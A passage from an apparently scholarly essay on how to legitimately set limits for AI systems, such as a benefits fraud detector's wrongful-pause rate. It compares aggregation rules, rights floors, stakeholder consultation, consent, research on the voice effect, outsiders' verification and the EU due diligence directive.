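Once each of the ten disabled claimants counts more than nine times, they set the median whenever they agree, whatever the other 90 respondents answer. This lets them block limits that are too loose, as a veto would, but unlike a veto it also lets them loosen the limit for others. If the ten answered 5% and everyone else 0.5%, the weighted median would be 5%.

The unanimity rule gives every respondent a veto. Oesterling and colleagues propose something similar for groups of annotators. They would add the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that the combined model takes account of whatever any group considers harmful. Because these rules can only make a conversation count as less safe, adding a group can make the model more cautious but never less. That suits a system whose false alarms do little harm, but it suits the benefits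 agency less well, because false alarms are the harm at issue there.

A veto proportional to a group's size is more moderate, but it can fail the people who need it. Under the proportional veto that Dong and colleagues adapted, the 40 claimants could together block three of the ten possible limits, but the 10 disabled claimants could block none by themselves. Their protection depends on their number and on whether other claimants share their view, not on how a limit would affect them.

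A rights floor is a minimum protection that no aggregation rule may trade away. For the agency, it could be a requirement that no group of claimants face a wrongful-pause rate above 1%. The survey could still make the limit stricter, but not looser:

L = min(survey result, 1%)

| Protection | Limit with the original answers | Limit if no disabled claimant takes part | Limit if one disabled claimant answers 0 |
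|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median (disabled claimants count four times) | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Veto for every respondent | 0.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Ordinary median with a floor | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Weights and vetoes protect people only if they take part and know what to ask for. The floor does not depend on their answers, so it also protects someone who missed the survey, misunderstood the question or felt pressure to accept 5%. For the same reason, it cannot adjust if 1% is too lenient and nobody in the survey objects.

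A floor can also be a procedure rather than a number. The agency could require a staff member to review any pause in payments that would leave a claimant without money for food, and keep paying the claimant until the review is over. That would protect her better than a promise that such mistakes will be rare.

### A floor that no procedure creates

Some people think the dispute between engagement and aggregation misses the point. On this view, what matters is that disabled claimants keep their rent money, and taking it from them is wrong regardless of any vote or meeting. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend a position of this type in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They want developers to hold AI systems to a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt them to people's differing values only above that minimum.

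Kazeev and Phan's main argument is that many widely held preferences are ones no AI system should serve. They cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In 67 countries, consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime. A system that represented local opinion would have to accommodate such views wherever they were dominant. They add that, in practice, developers represent only the people they happened to pay for annotation, not the public.

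Kazeev and Phan also reject a proposal to have stakeholders negotiate the standards, because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. They do not discuss corporate consultation, but the objection would apply to it. If a company asks a town's residents how its system should treat an unpopular minority, the residents may sincerely give a cruel answer, even in a well-run meeting.

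Within their floor, competence is the goal, and the other three requirements are constraints that no gain in competence can justify breaking. If nothing the system could do would satisfy all the constraints, it should refuse. Similarly, if no fraud detector could meet the 1% floor and still catch a useful amount of fraud, the agency should leave the detector off and have staff check the claims.

This structure would suit a rights floor, but Kazeev and Phan's floor has different content. In a country whose laws allowed it, an agency could be honest about its detector, get its facts right, catch a lot of fraud and still stop the payments of half its disabled claimants. Kazeev and Phan defend their four requirements on the grounds that each has an external benchmark, such as the facts for accuracy and results for competence. They say values such as gender roles have no such benchmark. A rule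 against leaving people destitute may not have one either.

Someone who wants a human rights floor could use the law as a benchmark. The Guiding Principles refer companies to the International Bill of Human Rights, which includes rights to social security and an adequate standard of living, and to the core conventions of the International Labour Organization. No survey by the agency can change these texts. But governments negotiated them, so a procedure helped produce this floor. A defender of the floor could answer that the governments recognised rights people already had. The procedure would then be evidence of what the rights are, and the agency would still have good reason to rely on it.

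### Interpretation, conflict and who speaks

The treaties do not specify error rates. A right to social security gives the agency a strong reason not to cut people off by mistake, but it does not determine whether the limit should be 0.5% or 1%. Somebody has to interpret the right, and an official who wants a lenient limit can interpret it leniently. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of their floor with reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This seems sensible, but it brings stakeholder engagement back into setting the floor. Even if claimants have no power to bargain the right away, they might be the best people to explain why 1% is too high.

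Rights can also conflict. To enforce a separate limit for disabled claimants, the agency has to know who is disabled, which intrudes on their privacy. The agency can manage this conflict by collecting little information and guarding it well. The grid operator could face a worse conflict if two streets each had a resident on a ventilator and it had power for only one street. A floor that forbids cutting off either resident cannot help the operator choose, and the harm would be equally severe for both. Talking to the residents beforehand might help, if one of them has a spare battery or could stay with a relative.

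Engagement can also fail when others speak for the people at risk. Suppose the agency invites the chair of a disability charity whose members mostly have steady pensions. The chair might accept a looser limit in return for a faster telephone line, which would help the members but not a claimant with irregular medical refunds. Or the claimant's partner, who controls the household's money, might attend in her place. In either case, the agency would have consulted "the disabled community" without hearing from the person most likely to lose her home.

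The Guiding Principles give the agency reason to look further, since they call for attention to people at heightened risk and to the different risks that women and men may face. But the agency has to notice that someone is missing. A secret ballot could help because it lets a claimant contradict the chair or her partner without either of them knowing. The agency could compare the private answers with what the leaders told it, and talk to more people if the two differ widely. The 1% floor would cover the claimant even if neither the meeting nor the ballot reached her, provided the agency knew enough about people in her position to measure how often it wrongly paused their payments.

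## Whether being heard amounts to authorisation

If a private developer supplies the benefits agency's fraud detector, someone at the company may end up choosing how often it can wrongly pause a payment. The developer could interview claimants first, or survey the public and adopt the median answer. Either way, it could truthfully say it had involved the people affected. But a claimant who loses a month's rent to a mistaken pause could still ask what gave a software company the right to set that limit.

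The agency could answer a similar question by citing the law under which it pays benefits, even if that law does not mention error rates. The developer has only a contract with the agency. If the developer has a right to decide for claimants, that right must come from somewhere else, most obviously from the procedure it used.

### The argument from coercion

Steingrüber and Baum set out how participation might supply such a right. They start from the justificatory gap, which is that nobody can prove a particular limit on wrongful pauses is correct. Supporters of participation hope that giving people a say will make the limit legitimate without such proof. The uncertainty extends to how morality interacts with the law and with social norms such as politeness, which an AI system also has to take into account. Some think moral reasons always come first, while others think a legal duty can sometimes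 outweigh them.

Supporters of participation still have to explain what would be wrong with leaving people out. They might say that the developer would be claiming authority over those people, meaning the power to give them real reasons to act, as a teacher has over pupils. Or they might say that it would be coercing them by restricting their freedom to act as they want. Steingrüber and Baum think the coercion complaint is stronger, because AI systems seldom give orders. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed makes its passenger go slower without commanding her to. The fraud detector likewise stops the claimant's money without telling her to do anything, and the people who coerce her are those who chose its limits.

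For this argument to favour participation over rule by experts, four claims have to be true:

1. The constraints on an AI system can really coerce people.
2. This coercion would otherwise be unjustified.
3. A participatory procedure can justify it.
4. Experts cannot prevent or justify it by themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four, but consider none of the problems decisive. They do not discuss corporate consultation or compare it with voting, so applying these conditions to engagement and aggregation extends their argument.

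### Applying the four conditions

Whether a system coerces people depends on their alternatives. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce its owner if she can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, but it would if everyone had to shop through it. By this test, the developer of one chatbot among many may need little authorisation from its users, as long as the other chatbots behave differently. Developers may need more authorisation when the people affected have no alternative, as with the benefits claimant, who cannot take her claim to another agency, and the woman on the ventilator, who cannot switch to another grid.

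This condition also affects whose approval matters. The fraud detector restricts claimants far more directly than taxpayers, so the approval that justifies coercion should come mainly from claimants. Engagement fits this better than the survey does, because it starts with the people most at risk. In the survey of 100 people, the median lets 60 taxpayers approve a restriction on the other 40 people. The developer could survey only claimants, but then taxpayers, who pay for undetected fraud, would have no say.

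It is harder to show that coercion is unjustified without participation. Someone who is deeply uncertain about values cannot easily be sure that coercion is wrong, although she might reply that she is more certain of this than of most other things. The developer might also have a different justification. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which scores each option A as follows:

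EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₖcₖ(A)

Here pⱼ is the decision-maker's confidence in moral view j, and cⱼ(A) is how choiceworthy option A is on that view. For example, a developer might be 70% confident in a view that gives a 5% limit a value of 10 and a 0.5% limit a value of 4, and 30% confident in a view that gives those limits values of 0 and 20. The 5% limit scores 7 and the 0.5% limit scores 8.8, so the developer should choose the 0.5% limit.

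The developer could do this calculation without speaking to any claimants. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the result is only as well justified as the rule, and that supporters of participation could call it the wrong kind of justification. That objection seems right when the decision-maker is a private company. Careful reasoning may show that the company's choice was sensible, but an outsider who reasoned just as carefully would not gain the right to set the limit.

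The same reply weakens arguments that participation gives better results. Supporters of voting sometimes cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 people the figure is over 99%. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time. The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivated participation, and a panel of experts could cite it too. Even where it holds, it shows only that the majority's limit is probably a good one, not that the organiser may impose it. Similarly, even if consultation improves a company's decisions, that does not show that the company may impose them.

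A participatory procedure also needs to be justified. It has rules about who may take part, how votes count or what makes a discussion fair, and some of the people affected could reasonably reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. A disabled claimant could reject the median because it ignores how badly a wrongful pause would hurt her. In a consultation, she could object that the company chose whom to invite and when to end the discussion. Publishing the rules in advance would inform her of them but would not give her a reason to accept them.

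When people disagree deeply, engagement may also produce too little agreement to settle the specification. After a good discussion, taxpayers and claimants might all accept that the agency should explain each pause and correct its mistakes quickly. The developer would still need a number, and whoever supplied it would be imposing a limit on everyone else. Aggregating people's answers by taking the median always produces a number, but it may restrict people who have not agreed to it. In the survey, the median overrides 40 people who rejected 5%.

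Finally, experts may be able to prevent the coercion without asking anyone, by making sure that people can choose between several differently designed systems. For benefits, the agency could let any claimant have a member of staff decide her claim instead. The detector would hardly coerce her if that took a day, but the choice would help little if it took three months and she had rent to pay. The agency does not need a vote to offer this, though it might need to ask claimants how long they could wait.

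Steingrüber and Baum suggest that a mixture may work best, at least in some settings. For instance, the public could identify the considerations that matter, experts could add any the public missed, and regulators could prevent any one system from becoming unavoidable. They leave open when and how to combine these elements. Their argument suggests that authorisation is most needed when people cannot avoid a system and its limits depend on disputed values. It does not establish that participation generally gives a developer the right to decide.

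### Who keeps the decision

A more direct objection to engagement is that it does not change who holds power. Deva (2023), in *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe*, argues that businesses lead human rights due diligence, with the company or its consultant designing the consultation and the people at risk taking part passively. The Guiding Principles acknowledge that some people are more vulnerable than others, but in Deva's view they do too little about the causes. Villagers may receive a long technical report and have no time to discuss it among themselves. Attending a meeting may cost someone a day's wages. A worker trapped in modern slavery may depend too heavily on the job to complain. The human rights experts whom companies hire to carry out due diligence may unintentionally worsen the imbalance by lending the company's actions some legitimacy.

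One of Deva's examples is a steel plant in the Indian state of Odisha. Thousands of farmers opposed the acquisition of their land, and an earlier developer, POSCO, had abandoned the site after years of protest. The new developer, JSW, held a public consultation and offered jobs and other ways of earning a living, and the project was still going ahead when Deva wrote. Deva sees the consultation and the offer as ways to get the plant built, not to address the farmers' concerns, and says that due diligence often becomes a "social legitimization tool".

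Deva's objection requires only that the farmers had no power to stop the plant by refusing. The standards themselves allow this, because they require engagement to be capable of changing the decision but leave the decision to the company. The objection does not depend on consultation being useless, which this case does not prove, and the offer may have left some farmers better off than they would otherwise have been. A project can also be legitimate despite local opposition if a body with the right to decide has approved it, as when a government takes land for a railway.

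Making due diligence compulsory does not necessarily give stakeholders the decision either. A French law of 2017 requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm. They may draft it with stakeholders, but as Deva notes, the law requires them to follow a process, not to achieve a result.

Deva wants future laws to require effective participation by independent trade unions and civil society groups at every stage, along with oversight by state agencies. Deva also wants "red lines" around activities in which no company could realistically respect all human rights. These changes would give affected people more power, but would not all provide authorisation in the same way. A union can speak for members who have chosen it, though perhaps not for customers or neighbours. If a state agency approves a company's decision, the right to decide comes at least partly from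 the law that empowers the agency.

### Consent and refusal

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than the other groups companies consult. Free, prior and informed consent means agreement that a community gives without pressure, before a project starts, and with the information it needs. The principle follows from Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, which includes control over their own territories.

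This is more limited than a right of veto, although people sometimes describe it as one. According to the United Nations' *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2013), a report by the Working Group on business and human rights, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith in order to obtain their consent. They must do this before adopting laws or policies that affect Indigenous peoples, and before projects such as mines that affect their land or resources. States have a general duty to seek consent, but they must obtain it only in some circumstances. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, these include relocating a community and storing hazardous materials on its land.

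These obligations fall on states. The Working Group advises companies to make sure the state's process is adequate and, if there isn't one, to consider carefully whether they can proceed without harming the community's rights. In 2013 the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body, adopted a commitment to "work to obtain" consent for new projects likely to do significant harm on traditional Indigenous lands. This goes further than consultation but does not commit companies to withdraw if the community refuses.

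The community should also control the process as far as possible. It should choose its own representatives and decide what counts as consent, which does not have to be unanimous. This answers the bootstrapping problem better than a company can, because the people affected have chosen the rules, but the answer is incomplete. The United Nations Working Group warns that customary procedures may exclude women, and that it can be unclear whether a community may later withdraw its consent. Consent may be revocable if the process did not respect the conditions for free, prior and informed consent.

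Benefits claimants are not a people with a right to self-determination, so they cannot rely on this standard. The standard would matter to an AI company that wanted to build a data centre on Indigenous land, but the community's consent would cover the use of its land, not the safety specifications of every system that ran there.

Extending a right of refusal to other groups would also raise the question of what happens when they use it. Consent is a more workable source of authorisation when refusing leaves people with a situation they can live with. If a community rejects a mine, it can usually keep the land as it is. If claimants reject the fraud detector, staff can go on checking claims by hand. But during a power shortage, every street could refuse to lose electricity, and the grid operator would still have to disconnect somebody.

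### Binding the developer

Input is advisory if the decision-maker may depart from it, and binding otherwise. A survey can leave the decision with the developer, just as a meeting can. If the median answer is 2% and the developer adopts 5%, it has broken no rule unless it had already committed to following the result.

| Procedure | Who makes the final choice | What a refusal can do |
|---|---|---|
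| Corporate consultation | The company | Oblige the company to respond, but not to stop |
| Survey without a commitment | The developer | Inform the developer |
| Survey with an enforceable commitment | The participants, under the developer's rule | Change the result if the rule gives it enough weight |
| Consent for most projects on Indigenous land | Usually the state | Show that the state has not achieved the aim of its consultation |
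| Consent for relocating an Indigenous community | The community | Stop the relocation |

A public promise to follow the survey is better than nothing, but the developer could change its mind. A contract or a law would make the commitment enforceable, but if only the agency could sue, claimants would depend on the agency to defend a result it might dislike.

A binding vote is not necessarily an authorisation either. A company could bind itself to a vote of its shareholders, who have no right to set limits for benefits claimants. In the survey, the developer would have chosen the 100 participants, written the question and decided to use the median. Participants drawn at random might closely resemble the public, but the public would not have appointed them to speak for it.

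Supporters of aggregation could reply that nobody chooses the voting system of the country they are born in, and the bootstrapping problem does affect governments as well as companies. However, citizens can elect a legislature that changes the electoral law, whereas participants in a developer's survey cannot replace the median with another rule, or replace the developer. The difference would shrink if a legislature adopted the rule or had a public body run the survey, but then much of the authority would come from public law.

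Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on how Meta moderates content, illustrates what a company can achieve by regulating itself. Abiri accepts that such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary. They may help justify how a platform uses its power, but they don't justify its having so much power. Abiri's preferred remedies include binding public law on developers' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest and change the rules.

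Abiri writes about what the public will recognise as rightful. A conclusion about normative legitimacy requires the further premise that a company needs public authorisation to set rules for people who cannot avoid them. The argument from coercion gives this premise some support, but it applies better to the claimant than to someone who can switch chatbots.

An authorisation may also go out of date. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the economic idea of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system can have many principals, including its developer, its users and the people its decisions affect, and it may serve some at the expense of others. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. LaCroix therefore treats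 alignment as ongoing governance, in which affected communities need ways to contest decisions. If that is right, one vote before release could not settle who may change the system two years later.

### What experiments on voice show

People often think a procedure is fair because it gave them a chance to speak, which psychologists call the voice effect. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over the process, such as the chance to present evidence, from control over the decision. A corporate consultation gives people some control over the process but none over the decision.

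Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether voice matters when it comes too late to change anything. They set a performance goal for 179 undergraduates working on a task. Some students could give their opinions before the experimenters fixed the goal, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students thought the procedure was fairest when they spoke before the decision, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect.

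Later work found that voice without influence can also affect behaviour. In two experiments in *Non-instrumental voice and extra-role behaviour*, by Platow, Filardo and colleagues, people who had this kind of voice did more beyond what their role required than people who had no voice. In the second experiment, perceptions of fairness explained the difference, but feeling respected by the group did not.

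The effect also appears outside laboratories. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews evidence from North America, Europe and Asia, including a New Jersey programme from the 1980s. To reduce a backlog of trials, the state sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory, non-binding arbitration. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases because many parties preferred a hearing. Their most common reason was wanting to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money. In similar programmes in federal courts, acceptance of an award was more strongly linked to how fair the procedure seemed than to the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). These correlations are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

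Part of the explanation is that voice makes people more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and told them the more creative half would win $5. Some students then explained why their ideas were creative, while the others wrote about their home towns. Before hearing the results, those who had explained their ideas were more confident of winning, averaging 0.21 on a standardised scale, compared with −0.30 for the others. Only half could win, so giving everyone a voice could not have improved everyone's chances. Across two studies, this optimism explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness.

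Hildreth and colleagues also mention that in experiments like the one by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, people who speak after a decision often believe they might still influence it. Some of the benefit of late voice may therefore come from this mistake, which a company could exploit by leaving it unclear whether a specification was still open to change.

These findings are good evidence about perceived legitimacy. A developer that listens to claimants will probably seem fairer to them, and they may be more willing to accept its decisions. But the findings also give a reason not to treat claimants' approval as evidence that the developer has a right to decide. If people rate a procedure as fairer even when they could not affect the outcome, a good rating does not show that they had any power. The chance to influence the outcome may still affect ratings somewhat, since the students preferred to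 speak before the decision. But a developer that reported only a high average score would not reveal whether it had heard claimants before or after deciding.

MacCoun describes a lawsuit in which the lawyers agreed on a settlement without their clients. One lawyer feared that his client would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair, and she then accepted the settlement. Unlike a resident at a company's meeting, she could have refused, but the hearing won her consent without changing the terms. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with clients more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

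Critics worry that being heard can distract people from unfair outcomes in this way. MacCoun takes the worry seriously, but also notes that it is uncomfortable for scholars to tell ordinary people they have misunderstood their own situation. The plaintiff may have had good reason to value being heard, regardless of how it affected her settlement. Tom Tyler, a leading researcher on the subject, says his model does not address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities.

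How people judge a procedure also depends on when they are asked. In a study by Tyler and two colleagues that MacCoun discusses, people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that seemed likely to get them the best result. Once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how it had treated them. Tyler and his colleagues trust the later judgement more because it reflects experience, while MacCoun suspects that people may partly be reconciling themselves to the outcome. A developer that surveyed claimants only after its meetings could therefore report high satisfaction among people who came to get the 5% limit lowered and failed.

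## What an outsider can check

A developer that surveys people after its own meetings and reports high satisfaction is evaluating its own work. An outsider, such as a journalist, a regulator or a claimant who was never invited, has little reason to rely on the result. Supporters of aggregation can point out that once the rule and the answers are public, anyone can redo the calculation instead of taking their word for it. This confirms only that the calculation is correct, and the developer is usually asking people to believe more than that.

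### How far proof reaches

Suppose the developer of the fraud detector surveys 100 people, takes the median and announces that it has proved its system stays within the limit the public chose. This announcement combines four claims:

1. The developer applied the aggregation rule correctly.
2. The system meets the specification within the world model.
3. The developer asked the right people, and they understood the question.
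4. The result is legitimate, so the developer may impose it.

If the developer publishes every answer without names, anyone with a spreadsheet can check the first claim by recomputing the median. This does not show that the answers are genuine, but the developer could give each respondent a code to find her own answer in the list. If the developer had altered ten of the 100 answers and 20 respondents chosen at random looked theirs up, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would notice. However, a controlling partner could demand a respondent's code and see how she had answered.

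A formal proof is unusually strong evidence for the second claim, because an outsider can run the checking program herself instead of trusting whoever wrote the proof. To do this, she needs the proof, the specification, the world model and enough access to the detector to know that the proof is about the system in use. A developer that treats its detector as a trade secret may show these only to a regulator, or to nobody, so the public may be unable to check a valid proof.

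Even a proof that everyone can check applies only within the world model. Suppose the developer proves that the system wrongly pauses at most 0.5% of legitimate claims, using a model in which everybody's income arrives monthly. In reality, 2% of legitimate claims come from people with irregular medical refunds, and the detector pauses all of them. The true rate could then be as high as 2.5%, or 2,500 wrongful pauses in every 100,000 legitimate claims instead of 500, although the proof contains no mistake. More generally, if the model misdescribes a share δ of legitimate claims, the most that follows from a proved limit L is:

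true rate ≤ L + δ

An outsider has to check real claims to establish that δ is small, because this can't be proved from the model alone. To be 95% confident that the true rate of wrongful pauses is below 0.5%, she would need a random sample of about 600 legitimate claims with no wrongful pauses, and another 600 from disabled claimants if they have a separate limit. Somebody would also have to investigate each claim carefully enough to know that it was legitimate, which costs money and is subject to error, as in any audit.

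The third claim is further from what a theorem could establish. An outsider can compare the sample with the population, read the questions and see how many people refused to answer. But if a disabled claimant answered 0.5%, an outsider cannot tell from the number whether she meant the rate for all claimants or for people like her. Unless the developer included a question to test whether respondents understood the difference, someone has to go back and ask them.

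The developer may have no right to decide even if the count is accurate and the proof is valid. Its legitimacy depends on arguments about coercion and authorisation, which no measurement of the system can settle.

Outsiders can check only two of an aggregator's four claims, so the objection that nobody can verify engagement also applies to the other two. Outsiders can check some things about engagement too, which weakens the aggregator's reply that two checkable claims are better than none.

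### What a consultation leaves behind

Most of the conditions for meaningful engagement produce some evidence, though each also has a part that an outsider cannot see.

| Condition | What an outsider could examine | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The dates of meetings, contracts and each version of the specification | Whether managers had already made up their minds |
| Disclosure | The documents participants received, and any requests the company refused | What the company knew and left out |
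| Attendance | Lists of the people invited and the people who came | Whether they felt free to speak, and whom the company overlooked |
| Responsiveness | What changed afterwards, and the company's reasons | Whether the company would have made the change anyway |
| Complaints | How many there were, how long they took and how they ended | Harm that nobody reported |

Some of this is easier to check for a safety specification than for a mine or a factory. If the developer's draft allows a wrongful-pause rate of 5% and the version after the meetings allows 2%, anyone can see the change, whereas a mining company's promise to be more considerate gives outsiders very little to test. The developer might have set the first limit high so that it could lower it later as a concession, but an outsider can look for signs of this too, such as an earlier test in which the detector already met the 2% limit.

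Evidence against good faith is easier to find than evidence for it. A contract that sets the limit, signed a month before the first meeting, would show that the consultation was a sham. No document could show as clearly that the managers were willing to change their minds.

### What companies publish

Companies provide little evidence for an outsider to check. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark scores large companies on their human rights performance. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Most companies fail to include rightsholders in their human rights due diligence*, 61% of the extractive and apparel companies it assessed showed they were taking at least one step of due diligence, up from 51% in 2018. Only 27% provided evidence of consulting rightsholders as part of the process. All of the top ten companies provided this evidence, compared with 20% of the other 100.

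A company may have talked to people and published nothing about it, so the missing evidence does not prove that the other 73% consulted nobody. Evidence can also overstate engagement, since a company can document a meeting that changed nothing. The gap between the top ten and the rest may partly reflect how well companies keep and publish records, because companies score higher on a benchmark when they can document their due diligence.

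*Why rightsholder consultation is the gateway to effective human rights due diligence*, a Business and Human Rights Resource Centre blog post that appears to date from 2020, cites an even lower figure from research on 250 listed companies in Southeast Asia. Only 16% showed any sign of engaging stakeholders, which is a weaker test than consulting the people at risk. The post criticises benchmarks that reduce respect for human rights to box-ticking, but it also recommends using consultation to measure whether a company is serious. A company that knows this has a reason to hold consultations just to score well.

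### What consultants saw

People who carry out due diligence can describe what the published reports leave out. Harrison (2023), in *Human Rights Due Diligence*, interviewed 22 consultants whom companies had paid to do some or all of this work. Several had clients who restricted what they could examine. One client let the consultant ask about workers' rights but not land. Another excluded union organising because it did not want trouble with the union. A third allowed conversations only with certain workers, and the consultant thought the interviews with managers felt staged. The final report of such an assessment could contain dates, job titles and a long list of interviews, and a reader still could not tell whom the client had kept away.

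The client often decided whether to publish as well. Some companies said at the start that they would publish the results, then changed their minds when they saw them. One consultant softened a finding that bullying was pervasive among a company's leaders because he feared that managers would otherwise ignore the rest of the report. Another found that companies commonly recorded a problem as solved without keeping documents or photographs of what they had done or asking the people affected whether they were satisfied.

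A company can carry out a human rights assessment and still miss serious abuse. In one case, a consultant discovered that a company's suppliers were implicated in the sexual exploitation of children. The company proposed joint action to a second company that used the same suppliers, but the second company's managers denied there was a problem because their own assessment had not found one. Their consultant had interviewed senior staff and some employees, but not the suppliers or the local communities.

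Consultants also disagreed about the minimum an assessment should include. Many made a single site visit, while one would use the term "impact assessment" only after two serious rounds of fieldwork. Most considered speaking to rightsholders essential, but some thought it was not always necessary or could wait until the client was ready. One had seen a large consulting firm replace a visit with an online survey of farmers. Others had lost contracts to competitors who charged less because they spent little or no time in the field. So when a company announces that it has carried out an assessment, an outsider cannot tell which of these things it did.

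Harrison looked for leading practitioners, partly by looking up who had written published assessments, so ordinary practice may be worse than these consultants' own work. But the consultants had a commercial reason to criticise cheaper competitors, and Harrison did not interview the affected people. The consultants' accounts are good evidence that the problems exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

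A consultant who had worked on many technology companies' assessments said that a product with perhaps three billion users was inherently different from a mine. Consulting a representative sample of people in so many countries was not feasible, and companies wanted to keep new products secret until launch. The consultant often spoke instead to experts on how technology affects groups such as children and women. The developer of the fraud detector would have less excuse not to consult claimants, because the benefits agency knows who they are and how to reach them.

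Another of Harrison's interviewees worried that human rights experts relied so heavily on conversations that they neglected satellite images and physical measurements. The closest equivalent for the fraud detector would be its error rates for different groups. An outsider could compare these rates with what claimants had told the developer. A large mismatch would be a reason to investigate either the data or the meetings.

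### The European directive

The European Union has turned part of the voluntary standard into law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires very large companies to look for harm to people and the environment, deal with it and consult stakeholders as they do so. In February 2026, before companies had to comply, the EU weakened the directive considerably.

| | Original directive | After the 2026 amendment |
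|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Stages with compulsory consultation | Five, one of them only "as appropriate" | Three |
| Monitoring of results | At least every 12 months | At least every 5 years |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |

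Member states must write the amended rules into national law by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, estimates in *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) that the rules still cover about 1,000 corporate groups, roughly 70% fewer than before.

The amendment also changed who counts as a stakeholder. The original text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's law database, named consumers, national human rights and environmental institutions, and environmental organisations, and also covered anyone else whose rights or interests the company could affect. The new definition covers workers, including those of subsidiaries and business partners, their unions, and individuals or communities whom the company directly affects or could directly affect, along with their legitimate representatives. ClientEarth describes this as excluding consumers,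 which seems too strong. Companies no longer have to treat consumers as stakeholders simply because they are consumers, but a consumer could still qualify as an individual whom a product directly affects.

Companies must still consult relevant stakeholders when they identify and prioritize harms, plan how to prevent or correct them, and provide a remedy. They no longer have to do so when they suspend a relationship with a business partner or choose indicators for monitoring their own performance. The change to indicators matters more for verification, because the choice of indicator determines which failures become visible. For example, a developer might track how quickly it answers complaints, even though claimants would have told it to track how many people missed their rent.

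Other parts of Article 13, which governs engagement, do create records. The current text on EUR-Lex (2026) requires companies to give the people they consult relevant and comprehensive information. Participants can make a reasoned request for more, and a company that refuses must explain why in writing. Companies must also protect participants from retaliation, including by keeping their names confidential. This confidentiality is sensible, but it limits what the public can learn about who attended.

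Companies must keep evidence of their due diligence for at least five years, a rule the amendment did not change. Routine monitoring is now required only every five years, so a company could lawfully discard its notes from one review just as the next falls due. It must review its measures sooner after a significant change, or if it has reasonable grounds to think they no longer work. It must also publish a statement every year, which could cover measures whose effects it last examined four years earlier.

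The amended directive gives supervisory authorities much better access than other outsiders. The amending text on EUR-Lex requires each member state to give its authority the power to demand information from companies and investigate them. The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or €45 million for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion, compared with at least €75 million under the old rule. ClientEarth believes that member states may still set a higher maximum, but this is doubtful because the preamble to the amendment refers to a uniform maximum limit, and the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* also describes the 3% as a cap.

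The directive might not help the benefits claimant even if the developer were large enough. A company's duties cover its own operations and parts of its supply chain, but on the customer's side they cover only the distribution, transport and storage of products. A court might decide that designing the detector is part of the developer's own operations, or it might decide that the harm comes from the agency's use of the detector and falls outside the directive. The directive applies more clearly to the people a supplier employs to label the developer's data.

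The directive also lets companies meet most of their duty to consult through industry schemes or schemes they run jointly with other organisations, but not as a substitute for consulting their own employees. The blog post from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites a decade-long study that found such joint schemes ineffective for holding companies accountable, partly because rightsholders were largely absent from their governing bodies.

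### Phone surveys and predictions

The amendment lists "digital solutions" among the resources that companies may use to identify harm. A market for these already exists. In *The “Digital Turn” of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation*, Eller and Duval (2026) studied three providers and found two very different ideas of what engaging stakeholders means.

Two of the companies, &Wider and Ulula, contact people by phone. An &Wider survey takes about five minutes and has 20 simple questions. Workers choose a language and answer by pressing 1, 2 or 3, so they do not need to be able to read. The answers are anonymous, and an algorithm checks them for patterns that suggest interference. Ulula also uses text messages and apps, and presents its questions in random order to make it harder for managers to coach workers. Both companies offer vouchers or other rewards for taking part.

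A phone survey may be better than a meeting for some purposes. A worker who would say nothing in front of her manager might press 3 to report unpaid overtime, and a survey can reach thousands of people who would never meet a consultant. A company can also compare the answers between factories and over time.

The third company, Prewave, uses AI to predict where a client's suppliers might cause harm. Its software collects news reports, social media posts and public databases rather than asking people. Suppliers can improve their scores by uploading certificates and policies, apparently with limited scrutiny of their quality. Prewave claims to reduce a company's workload by a factor of 40 compared with questionnaires. The people whose posts it analyses may not know that it exists, and they cannot correct its conclusions. The results are likely to miss harm that leaves few traces online, such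 as slow pressure on wages from a buyer's low prices.

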